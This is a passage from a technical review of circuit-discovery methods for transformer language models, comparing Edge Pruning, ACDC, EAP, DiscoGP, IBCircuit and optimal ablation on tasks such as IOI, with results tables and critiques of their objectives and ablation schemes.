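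Bhaskar and colleagues also didn't compare Edge Pruning with any other learned-mask method, although subnetwork probing had come close to ACDC in the earlier comparison. Edge Pruning differs from subnetwork probing in several ways, including the masks on edges, the adjustable penalty and the search for a threshold. Training only node masks in the same way would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the edges.

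### Running time and memory

To compare how much compute the three methods need, Bhaskar and colleagues ran them on IOI at 96.6% sparsity, which leaves about 1,100 edges, with training sets of three sizes. Each run used one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Seconds | KL, 400 prompts | Seconds | KL, 100,000 prompts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
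| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | 0.88 | 40,759 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.66 | 43 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.22 | 2,931 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

If the full model assigned one name a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.25 would mean that the circuit assigns that name 78%. A divergence of 0.92 would mean 40%, and 3.47 would mean 3%.

With 200 prompts, EAP takes 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes, and ACDC over five hours, so EAP suits anyone who needs a rough answer quickly. ACDC's running time roughly doubles when the number of prompts doubles, and at that rate 100,000 prompts would take more than 100 days. More data made little difference to the quality of any method's circuits. With 500 times as many prompts, Edge Pruning's divergence fell from 0.25 to 0.20, and EAP's rose slightly.

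In the last two columns, Edge Pruning is both the fastest and the most faithful method. But its running time hardly changes with the size of the training set because it always takes 3,000 steps of 32 prompts, or 96,000 prompts in total. It goes through the small training set 480 times and the largest one not quite once. *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up ACDC by running parts of the model at low numerical precision, argues that this flat running time doesn't reflect how Edge Pruning would behave if it trained until convergence on larger datasets.

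*PAHQ* includes a second run of Edge Pruning on IOI, on a slower NVIDIA H20. The KL divergences after different numbers of steps were:

| Training prompts | 400 steps | 800 steps | 1,600 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.56 | 2.38 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 3.83 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 4.17 | 2.41 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

These results weaken the criticism. After 3,000 steps, the circuit from 100,000 prompts was at least as good as the one from 200, so a single pass through the large dataset was enough on this task. The results also almost exactly match the original divergences. The number of steps can't be much lower, though, since after 400 steps the circuits were as bad as EAP's. A task with more varied prompts might well need more than 3,000 steps.

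The full run took about three and a half hours and used 33 GB of memory on that hardware. The low-precision version of ACDC took 22 minutes and used 5 GB, but its circuit had a divergence of 0.83.

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method first to narrow the search, and Gu and colleagues did this with EAP. They set EAP's threshold very low, so that it removed only edges with tiny scores, and used the scores of the remaining edges to set the starting values of the masks. On IOI at 94% sparsity, the combination had a KL divergence of 0.188 after 1,579 seconds, compared with 0.190 after 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. The threshold had to be low because, at high sparsity, EAP drops some of the S-inhibition heads, which suppress the wrong name but each have a small effect alone. The combined method kept all four. Gu and colleagues tested it only on IOI in GPT-2 small, so it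 is unclear from their results how safe the combination is elsewhere.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) lists problems that remain despite such shortcuts. Every training step still needs a backward pass through the model, and every candidate edge needs its own trainable mask value. The optimisation is also non-convex, so it can settle on a solution that isn't the best. The number of masks is manageable when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, but it can become very large when the model is split into much smaller units.

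### Two compiled transformers

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on the two compiled transformers from Conmy and colleagues' study, whose correct circuits are known. The compiler Tracr built both from short programs. The xproportion program outputs, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are an x, and compiles to two layers. The other program reverses a list and compiles to three layers. Edge Pruning recovered every edge of both circuits and kept no wrong ones.

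These runs used zero ablation, as Conmy and colleagues had, so the corrupted values in the equation were all zero and an edge with mask $z$ carried $z\,y$. The choice matters here because ACDC did badly on list reversal with interchange ablation. Zero ablation probably disrupts a compiled model less than a trained one, because Tracr gives each program variable its own coordinates, where a zero mostly means that nothing has been written.

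Edge Pruning needed some tuning to succeed on list reversal. With the first settings, the penalty was either too weak or too strong. Raising the number of steps from 720, as used for the other program, to 6,000 solved this, and the run still took less than five minutes. A researcher who doesn't know the right circuit can only use the circuit's size and KL divergence to tell whether the settings are wrong.

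ACDC also recovers both circuits under zero ablation, so on this test Edge Pruning outperforms only subnetwork probing, which chose edges less accurately on both models.

### Boolean expressions in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B, which is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. They asked whether the model solves a task the same way when it gets an instruction as when it gets examples.

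The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True", each with three to six literals and up to three levels of nesting. In the instruction setting, the prompt included an instruction to evaluate the expression as True or False. In the few-shot setting, the prompt began with three solved expressions instead of an instruction. The researchers trained one circuit for each setting on 3,840 expressions and tested both circuits in both settings. They also tested the edges that the two circuits share. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers, and agreement is the percentage of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave the same answer.

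| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Agreement, instruction | Agreement, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00 | 89.25 | 100 | 100 |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 | 90.00 | 79.00 |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 | 84.50 | 91.25 |
| Shared edges | 653 | 72.50 | 68.25 | 79.75 | 72.50 |

The total appears to leave out edges from the initial embedding. The formula that gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small gives 3,877,661 for a model with 40 layers of 40 heads, and 4,841 of these start at the embedding. Subtracting them gives exactly the number in the table.

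Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's edges and comes within three points of the model's accuracy in the setting the circuit was trained on. The instruction circuit loses only 2.75 points of accuracy, but it gives a different answer from the model on 10% of prompts. If both always answer True or False, the circuit alone is wrong on about 6.4% of prompts and the model alone is wrong on about 3.6%, so these differences partly cancel in the accuracy.

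The two circuits share 653 edges, or 62.7% of the smaller one. Bhaskar and colleagues describe this as over 1,700 times the overlap expected by chance. If each circuit were a random selection of edges, the expected overlap would be

$$\frac{1{,}041\times1{,}464}{3{,}872{,}820}\approx0.39$$

edges, and 653 is about 1,660 times that. The published figure is therefore slightly too high, although the difference doesn't affect the argument.

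The random baseline is a bigger problem. Edge Pruning removes whole components through the node masks, so the remaining edges connect a limited set of nodes, and any two circuits in the same model may favour the same highly connected components. If both runs had chosen from the same 10,000 edges, random choice would give an overlap of about 150, and the actual overlap of 653 would be only four times that. Circuits for two unrelated tasks in CodeLlama would have made a better control. The overlap can also be compared with that between repeated runs on a single task. The instruction and few-shot circuits have an intersection over union of 35%, while 12 runs with different random seeds on GPT-2 small mostly gave 50% to 70% for each task.

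In the cross-evaluation, the few-shot circuit is 3.5 points less accurate on instruction prompts than the circuit trained for them, and the instruction circuit is almost 13 points less accurate on few-shot prompts than the few-shot circuit. Most of the machinery for instruction prompts therefore seems to be in the few-shot circuit too, but the model also uses something for few-shot prompts that the instruction circuit lacks. The shared edges alone give 72.5% accuracy on instruction prompts and 68.25% on few-shot prompts. Both are well above guessing, but the few-shot figure is 21 points below the full model's. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that one mechanism explains a large part of the behaviour in both settings but needs additional components to explain the rest. They trained each circuit only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

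Each run used 32 H100s for about 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours, compared with 0.75 for a typical GPT-2 run. That is about 1,500 times the compute for a model with about 120 times as many edges, though the larger runs also took twice as many steps. The researchers estimate that the whole project took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and these two circuits account for nearly half of it.

Still, most of the two circuits remains unexplained. Bhaskar and colleagues worked out one small part of the few-shot circuit, which involves two attention heads. In an expression like "a and b", head 16 in layer 8 attends from the operator to the token before it. Head 24 in layer 10 attends from b to the operator and reads what the first head wrote there. The two heads could therefore gather both operands and the operator at b and compute the result.

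The same pattern appears when a is a long bracketed expression, even though the model may not have finished evaluating it by then. They conjecture that the model guesses its value, carries on with the next step, and checks the guess in later layers, which would let it do two steps of a sequential calculation at the same time. They didn't test this by intervening on the two heads.

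## 2024: matching the model or solving the task

Edge Pruning, published in June 2024, trains its masks to copy the full model's predictions, including the mistakes. In July, Yu and colleagues published the first version of DiscoGP, whose masks only have to reproduce the answer the model would choose. Edge Pruning replaces missing parts with values from a corrupted prompt, while DiscoGP replaces them with zeros. These choices can determine whether a circuit looks excellent or useless.

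### Four objectives and one prompt

Let $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the probabilities that the full model and the masked model give to the next word $y$. Edge Pruning minimises the KL divergence between the two over all words. DiscoGP minimises $-\ln q(\hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is the answer that the full model prefers. Subnetwork probing uses the correct answer $y^*$ instead of $\hat y$, which rewards accuracy. A mask can also be trained to make a logit difference as large as possible or equal to the full model's.

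These objectives mostly agree when the model is right and confident, but they conflict when it is wrong. GPT-2 small gets roughly 8% to 20% of IOI prompts wrong, depending on the prompts. Suppose the right answer is "Mary", but the model slightly prefers "John". The table below gives invented numbers for three circuits on that prompt, with all other words grouped as one. Lower is better in the three loss columns.

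| | "Mary" | "John" | Other | KL divergence | Loss on the model's answer | Loss on the true answer | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.92 | −0.12 |
| Close copy | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| Corrected circuit | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 3.00 | 0.22 | 2.77 |
| Overconfident circuit | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.53 | 0.02 | 4.61 | −4.58 |

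Training on the true answer or maximising the logit difference would select the corrected circuit, which does the task better than the model but is a poor explanation of a model that answers "John". Training on the model's own answer selects the overconfident circuit, although the model barely favoured that answer. Minimising KL divergence selects the close copy. Matching the logit difference also selects the close copy, but it ignores every word except the two names, so a circuit that gave them only 1% of the probability between them could match equally well.

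### Accuracy or KL divergence

In the 2024 version of their paper, Yu and colleagues object to both of the usual measures. They criticize the logit difference because it uses the model's scores before conversion to probabilities, and because outliers can dominate its average. The first objection is weak, since the logit difference depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The second is justified. For example, logit differences of −1, −1 and 14 on three prompts average 4, close to GPT-2 small's 4.11 on IOI, but two of the three answers are wrong.

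They object to KL divergence because a circuit only has to keep one ability. They argue that comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary penalises the circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. They therefore measure the circuit's accuracy on the task, which they call functional faithfulness.

Whether the rest of the vocabulary matters depends on where the task begins. After "John gave a drink to", a model has to work out that a name is likely before it can choose between two names. If that step is part of the task, a circuit that puts most of its probability on words that aren't names has failed. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a 51% preference for the correct name from a 99% preference. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) scores the correct word against a fixed list of alternatives, but also measures KL divergence, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces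 the model's output.

KL divergence also has a numerical weakness. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) scores edges by ablating them one at a time and finds that rounding errors make scores below about $10^{-6}$ unreliable and sometimes negative. This changes which minor edges pass a threshold but hardly affects the ranking of the highest-scoring ones. Mask training is probably less affected, because it cuts thousands of edges at once and the divergence is usually far larger.

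### How DiscoGP works

In the later version of the paper, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), Yu, Niu and colleagues call their result a sheaf, meaning a set of edges and weights that can do the task with everything else removed. Their method, DiscoGP, trains one gate for every edge and one for every weight inside the components. It uses the straight-through Gumbel gates of Jang and colleagues, which are exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass, so each training step runs a real subnetwork.

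The objective adds three losses. The fidelity loss is $-\sum_i\log p_m(\hat y_i\mid x_i)$, where $p_m$ is the output distribution of the model with mask $m$ and $\hat y_i$ is the full model's answer to prompt $x_i$. The completeness loss concerns what remains after removing the circuit, that is, the model with the reversed mask $1-m$:

$$L_{\text{complete}}=-\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1K\log p_{1-m}(y_k\mid x_i).$$

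Here $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are the possible answers. With two answers, the loss per prompt has its minimum, 0.69, when the remaining model gives each a probability of 50%, and it rises to 1.20 at 90% and 10%. The loss helps with the OR gate, where a circuit needs only one of the two active inputs to reproduce the output. If the circuit contains only one, the other stays in the remaining model, which still answers correctly, so the completeness loss is high until the circuit contains both. Bayazit and colleagues used a similar term to suppress facts, but spread the probability over the whole vocabulary instead of only the possible answers.

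The sparsity loss is the average probability that a weight's gate is open plus the average probability that an edge's gate is open. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights outside its embeddings and about 32,000 edges, so one open edge adds as much to the loss as roughly 2,600 open weights.

None of these losses requires the open parts to connect to each other. A head might keep its incoming edges while all its outgoing edges are closed, so it does nothing. After training, DiscoGP removes every component whose weights are all closed. It then searches backwards from the output and deletes the edges it doesn't reach, a step that can't change any prediction.

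DiscoGP uses zero ablation, so closing an edge removes its term from the later component's input. Yu and colleagues think that for almost any purpose, a circuit isn't worth finding if it can't work on its own.

### Results on GPT-2 small

They tested GPT-2 small on IOI, on six tasks about grammatical agreement, and on facts such as "The capital city of Canada is". For the facts, they used only prompts that the full model answers correctly. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs for IOI, one agreement task with irregular nouns ("Laurie hasn't lifted those", followed by "cacti" or "cactus"), and the facts. Chance is 50% on IOI and the agreement task, and close to zero on the facts.

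| Task | Method | Accuracy of the circuit | Accuracy after removing it | Weights kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | ACDC | 51.6 | 50.6 | 100 | 2.45 |
| | Edge masks only | 100 | 49.9 | 100 | 2.97 |
| | Weight masks only | 98.4 | 57.5 | 1.87 | 100 |
| | DiscoGP | 100 | 49.2 | 1.79 | 2.03 |
| Irregular nouns | ACDC | 62.7 | 39.3 | 100 | 6.61 |
| | Edge masks only | 67.1 | 48.0 | 100 | 2.46 |
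| | Weight masks only | 94.3 | 53.6 | 0.26 | 100 |
| | DiscoGP | 95.8 | 47.2 | 0.24 | 1.68 |
| Facts | ACDC | 1.0 | 0.6 | 100 | 5.35 |
| | Edge masks only | 90.4 | 0.7 | 100 | 2.97 |
| | Weight masks only | 91.8 | 0.8 | 2.83 | 100 |
| | DiscoGP | 93.1 | 0.6 | 2.77 | 2.91 |

ACDC's circuits fail when run on their own, even though Yu and colleagues let them keep more edges than DiscoGP's circuits. Weight masks alone come within two points of DiscoGP's accuracy in all eight rows of results, so the main benefit of adding edge masks is a much simpler graph. Edge masks alone do well on IOI and facts but poorly on several agreement tasks.

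The methods differ much less in the model's accuracy after their circuits are removed. ACDC's IOI circuit does no better than chance on its own, yet removing it also reduces the rest of the model to chance. Replacing about 800 edges with zeros is apparently enough to break GPT-2 small on this task, whether or not those edges form a working circuit. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) reports the same two kinds of test, but uses "completeness" for how well the circuit works alone and "faithfulness" for the damage from removing it.

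The accuracies for facts were measured on the prompts used in training, but Yu and colleagues also tested each of the 12 relations on new prompts. Averaged over the relations, DiscoGP's accuracy on the test prompts is 77.6%, compared with 72.7% for weight masks and 72.3% for edge masks. For the relation that asks what a city is the capital of, DiscoGP's accuracy falls from 94.6% on training prompts to 57.7% on test prompts. Yu and colleagues expected a gap because a model stores different facts in different places. But that also means these masks partly locate the training facts themselves, not only a general mechanism for recalling facts.

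They also merged the masks for pairs of agreement tasks, keeping every part that either mask kept. The merged circuits scored between 80% and 100%. Related agreement tasks shared 18% to 21% of their edges, and less similar ones shared 15% to 16%, so overlap is only weakly related to task similarity.

### How much an interchange leaves in place

Yu and colleagues defend zero ablation by arguing that interchange ablation removes too little. They ran GPT-2 small on clean prompts and on corrupted copies, and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors each edge carried in the two runs. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

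| Task | Average over prompts | Value from the corrupted prompt | Value from an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| IOI | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| Facts | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

On IOI, an edge supposedly cut by interchange ablation still carries a vector almost identical to the original. Yu and colleagues conclude that a lot of information about the task flows through such edges, and that tests based on interchange ablation are too lenient.

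Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.996 differ by about 9% of that length, and the answer depends on this small difference. If every edge carried its corrupted value, the model would produce its corrupted output and give the two names about equal probability. The similarity therefore measures how much the two prompts have in common, and interchange ablation deliberately keeps what they share.

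The structure of the IOI prompts probably raises the average similarity further. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vectors for the words before the changed name are identical in both runs. The changed name comes late in IOI prompts, so if the average covers every word, many of the similarities in it are exactly 1. In the agreement prompts, the changed word is the subject, near the start, and the similarity is lower.

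Yu and colleagues are right, though, that an interchange circuit still relies on the missing edges for whatever the two prompts share.

### Objections to zeros

ACDC's low scores come partly from a mismatch between how the search and the test removed edges. Yu and colleagues ran the released ACDC code, and the first version of their paper labels the method "edge patching", so the search most likely replaced the values on removed edges with values from other prompts (interchange ablation). The test replaced them with zeros. Values from other prompts preserve information that all the prompts share, so the search could drop the edges that carry it, but the test then removed that information. The mismatch may not explain everything, since ACDC also did badly on varied IOI prompts when Bhaskar and colleagues used interchange ablation for both the search and the test.

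Yu and colleagues also tried mean ablation on IOI and report 100% accuracy for DiscoGP and 51.6% for ACDC. But ACDC's accuracy and edge count are the same as under zero ablation, and its KL divergence and its accuracy after circuit removal match the zero-ablation results for a different task. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The older objection to zero ablation is that zeros push a component's input outside its normal range. Yu and colleagues reject this as a reason to avoid the method, because only zeros remove all of the information. Haider and colleagues, whose node-pruning method uses interchange ablation, reply that under zero ablation a mask may learn to compensate for the unusual inputs instead of finding the mechanism the model normally uses.

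Under zero ablation, the smallest circuit that solves a task can include a head that has no net effect in the full model. For example, a component could output $\max(0,\,t-20)$, where $t$ is the sum of its inputs. One input is 3 when "Mary" is the right answer and 0 otherwise. The other inputs are always 8 and 12 from two MLP blocks, and 20 and −20 from two heads that cancel each other. When "Mary" is right, $t=23$ and the output is 3. Under interchange ablation, the circuit needs only the edge that carries the 3. Under zero ablation, that edge alone gives $t=3$ and an output of 0. The smallest circuit that works has two edges, because it also needs the head that supplies 20 to bring the output back to 3.

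A learned constant in place of each missing value, the approach of optimal ablation, is one possible compromise between zeros and corrupted values.

### Two names and the rest of the vocabulary

Haider and colleagues compared DiscoGP with Edge Pruning and with their own method on GPT-2 small, computing the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.

| Task | Method | KL divergence | Logit difference | Accuracy (%) |
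|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 0.169 | 3.618 | 95.2 |
| | DiscoGP | 6.687 | 8.750 | 93.1 |
| | Node pruning | 0.466 | 5.012 | 95.8 |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 0.070 | 3.983 | 98.8 |
| | DiscoGP | 5.090 | 5.375 | 95.2 |
| | Node pruning | 0.337 | 4.735 | 98.4 |

DiscoGP has the largest logit difference on both tasks and by far the worst KL divergence. Its logit difference of 8.75 makes the right name about 6,300 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with about 37 times for Edge Pruning's 3.62. But if the full model were certain of the right name, DiscoGP's KL divergence of 6.69 would mean the circuit gives that name a probability of about 0.1% and almost all of the rest to words other than the two names.

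DiscoGP's training probably allows this. Yu and colleagues turn each IOI prompt into a choice between two names, and in the 2024 version they computed the KL divergence over those two names only. If the fidelity loss also compares only the two names, nothing in it keeps them more likely than the other 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. That would explain the KL divergence of 0.02 they reported on IOI, which is not comparable with 6.69.

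The objective may not be the only cause. Haider and colleagues point out that DiscoGP's zero ablation limits the comparison, since it also removes the background that makes a name likely. Training DiscoGP's masks with zero ablation and a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary would separate the effect of the objective from that of the ablation, but neither group reports such a run.

On the greater-than task, DiscoGP's accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 97.0% for Edge Pruning. A loss that rewards the model's single preferred answer may suit this task badly, because dozens of years are valid answers and the model spreads its probability over them.

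### Combining the two aims

Haider and colleagues train on both aims at once. Their loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+\max\big(0,\;\mu-(h_{\text{right}}-h_{\text{wrong}})\big)\Big)+\lambda\sum_i P(m_i\neq0),$$

where $h_{\text{right}}$ and $h_{\text{wrong}}$ are the circuit's logits for the right and wrong answers and $\mu$ is a margin. With a margin of 3, a logit difference of 2 costs 1 and any difference above 3 costs nothing. The circuit therefore gains nothing from a logit difference of 8.75, unlike one trained to make the difference as large as possible.

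The two terms still conflict when the model is wrong. In the earlier example, the KL divergence favours the close copy that answers "John", while the margin term favours the corrected circuit that answers "Mary". In the results above, node pruning's logit difference and KL divergence both lie between those of Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, but its circuits have far fewer components.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, start from the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory. A good summary of some data keeps what predicts the target and discards the rest. Applied to circuits, this means minimising

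$$-I(Y;C)+\beta\, I(G;C),$$

where $I$ is mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reveals about another), $Y$ is the full model's output, $C$ the circuit and $G$ the whole model. Neither term can be computed exactly. The bound they use for the first is the KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit, so IBCircuit also trains on matching the model.

Its masks don't need corrupted prompts. A partly closed gate mixes the component's activation with random noise:

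$$\hat h_i=m_i h_i+(1-m_i)\,\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the component's activations over the batch. The noise keeps an input near its usual size, which zeros don't, and it is unrelated to the prompt.

The second term of the objective becomes a penalty on how much of the original signal passes through. For a single component, if $z$ is the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations, the penalty is

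$$-\ln(1-m)+\tfrac12\big((1-m)^2+m^2z^2-1\big).$$

For $z=1$ it is 0 when the gate is shut, 0.44 at $m=0.5$ and 2.21 at $m=0.9$, and it grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1. An $L_0$ penalty never exceeds its fixed price for an open gate, whereas this one keeps every gate from opening completely. Bian and colleagues therefore rank the gates after training and keep as many as they want. (Their printed formula adds up all the gates before taking the logarithm and contains a minus sign that would make the logarithm undefined, so it needs care in use.)

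Training without the penalty only slightly reduced the method's agreement with the hand-found IOI circuit, while training without the KL divergence reduced it much more. Replacing the penalty with the $L_0$ version from subnetwork probing gave clearly worse task scores and KL divergence on greater-than, except in circuits of fewer than 20 nodes.

IBCircuit found more faithful edge circuits than ACDC and EAP on IOI and greater-than. But its node circuits did worse than ACDC's on greater-than when the circuits were small. Bian and colleagues suggest that greater-than is harder to learn because it has no single right answer. They still needed corrupted prompts to test the finished circuits, because the test used interchange ablation.

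On IOI, circuits with more than 90 nodes had a logit difference of around 4, lower than other methods reached. Bian and colleagues count a higher value as better, but GPT-2 small's own logit difference is 4.11 on the prompts Conmy and colleagues used, so a circuit near 4 may match the model more closely than one well above it. In Bian and colleagues' largest test, on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million edges), circuits with 30,000 to 70,000 edges had a higher logit difference than EAP's. They compared no other measure there, so it is again unclear whether the higher value means a closer match to the model.

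## 2024: learned ablation values, stuck gates and the control of sparsity

Replacing a removed part with zeros can push other components' inputs outside their normal range, and replacing it with values from a corrupted prompt preserves whatever the two prompts share. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead uses a constant trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible. Li and Janson also designed a new random gate, because training with hard concrete gates often leaves mask values stuck between 0 and 1.

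### The least damaging constant

Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$, and $M(x;a)$ its output when the constant $a$ takes the place of one component's output. Optimal ablation uses

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb E_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x;a)\big)\Big].$$

Li and Janson use the same $a^*$ for every prompt in the task. No formula gives its value, so they start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent.

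They argue that a replacement value can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information that later components needed. Spoofing introduces false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or conflicts with information from other components. Only the harm from deletion reflects how important the component is.

Suppose a model chooses between two equally common labels, relies on a single component to identify the right one, and gives that label a probability of 0.9. Replacing the component's value with a neutral constant that makes both probabilities 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.37 from the original output. Resample ablation instead uses the component's value from another random prompt of the task. Half the time that prompt has the same label, and the divergence is zero. Otherwise the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9, and the divergence is 1.76.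 The average is 0.88, which is 0.51 higher than with the constant. This difference is due to spoofing, since both methods remove the same amount of information.

Li and Janson call any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt a total ablation. Optimal ablation has the lowest average loss of all total ablations, including zero, mean and resample ablation. If $g(a)$ is the average loss with the constant $a$, a random replacement $A$ has an average loss of $\mathbb E[g(A)]$, which can't be lower than the minimum $g(a^*)$.

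The proof doesn't cover interchange ablation, because the corrupted prompt is matched to the original, so its values can carry information about the original. In Li and Janson's IOI prompts, corruption replaces Alice and Bob with Charlie and David but keeps the order of the names. If Alice comes first and is repeated in the original, Charlie comes first and is repeated in the corrupted prompt. A head that encodes only that the first name is the repeated one would have nearly the same value in both runs, so interchange ablation would hardly show the effect of removing it. Matched prompts are also hard to write for many tasks. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city" shifts every later word by one position.

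Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing completely. If a component always sends a strong, definite signal, there may be no neutral constant. A constant can also carry information shared by all the prompts, such as the fact that a name comes next. A circuit can then leave out the components that normally supply this information, as it can with interchange ablation.

### Results with learned constants

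Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small separately on IOI:

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Interchange | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal loss as a share of this one, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with interchange ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

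For the median component, optimal and interchange ablation give almost the same loss, but the average loss is eight times as high under interchange ablation, so a few components must account for most of the gap. These are probably heads that pass on a name, because a head that outputs "Charlie" in a sentence about Alice and Bob raises the loss more than one that outputs no name.

For circuits, Li and Janson train one constant per component and send it along every removed edge leaving that component. The constant is the same at all word positions except the start of the text. On IOI, the KL divergence of their best circuits with 1,000 edges was 32% lower with optimal ablation than with interchange ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

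Li and Janson also tested the hand-found circuits. With optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit on IOI and 42% lower on greater-than. With the other ablations, optimised circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones had losses 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on greater-than. Li and Janson take the hand-found circuits to be roughly right and conclude that the other ablations exaggerate their faults. But the optimal ablation constants may also compensate for something these circuits lack.

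In GPT-2 small, the constants total about 19,000 trained numbers, so they could in principle store part of the task. Li and Janson tested this by fitting constants to random circuits of 400 to 500 edges. On IOI, these circuits had an average KL divergence of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for optimised circuits and 4.26 for random circuits under interchange ablation. The constants therefore helped but came nowhere near solving the task. This control randomises the circuit but keeps the trained model, so it doesn't show how much the constants contribute when they are trained together with the masks. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for a task, but they consider this unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

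They also tried learned constants on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Earlier researchers had added noise to the subject of a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored some layers' outputs to see how much of the right answer's probability returned. When a learned constant replaced the subject instead, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of it. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The results differ partly because the noise removed less information, leaving the right answer a probability of 12.3%, against 8.7% with the constant and 30.6% in the intact model.

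### Uniform gradient sampling

The best constants for optimal ablation change with every candidate circuit, so ACDC and EAP can't search with it. Mask training avoids this problem because gradient descent updates the masks and the constants together. But if each edge gets a coefficient between 0 and 1, training tends to settle on the best intermediate value, as with the two masks at 0.5 on the OR gate.

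Li and Janson therefore start from a problem with no intermediate values. Each edge $k$ is in the circuit $C$ with probability $\theta_k=\sigma(\tilde\theta_k)$, where $\tilde\theta_k$ is the trainable number. Leaving the penalty aside, the average loss changes with $\theta_k$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_k}=\mathbb E_{x,C}\big[L(C\text{ with }k)-L(C\text{ without }k)\big].$$

Measuring this directly would take an extra run of the model for each of the 32,491 edges. An unbiased estimate from the loss alone, similar to REINFORCE, worked poorly because most of its variation came from which other edges were in the sample.

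Their alternative uses the fact that the difference between two values of a function equals the integral of its slope between them. If $\alpha$ is the share of an edge's clean value that gets through, then

$$L(\alpha=1)-L(\alpha=0)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha=\mathbb E_{u\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1)}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha}\Big|_{\alpha=u}\right].$$

The slope at one random partial ablation is therefore an unbiased estimate of the effect of full removal, and one backward pass gives the slopes for all edges. EAP-IG also averages slopes between the removed and kept states, but it moves all the edges together. Here, when an edge is partially ablated, most of the others are fully kept or fully removed.

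Uniform gradient sampling draws each edge's $\alpha_k$ as follows, with $w_k=\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$:

- uniformly between 0 and 1, with probability $w_k$
- exactly 1, with probability $\theta_k-\tfrac12 w_k$
- exactly 0, with probability $1-\theta_k-\tfrac12 w_k$

| $\theta_k$ | Removed | Partly ablated | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.090 | 0.055 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.985 |

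In a batch, let $N_k$ be the number of samples in which edge $k$ is partly ablated. The estimate averages the slopes from those samples only:

$$\hat g_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{j:\,0<\alpha_k^{(j)}<1}\frac{\partial L^{(j)}}{\partial\alpha_k^{(j)}}.$$

Raising $w_k$ partly ablates the edge more often, which gives a less noisy estimate for that edge but disturbs the estimates for all the others. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and Janson found that the best $w_k$ is proportional to $\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$ times the standard deviation of the edge's slope. Including the standard deviation didn't improve their results, so they dropped it.

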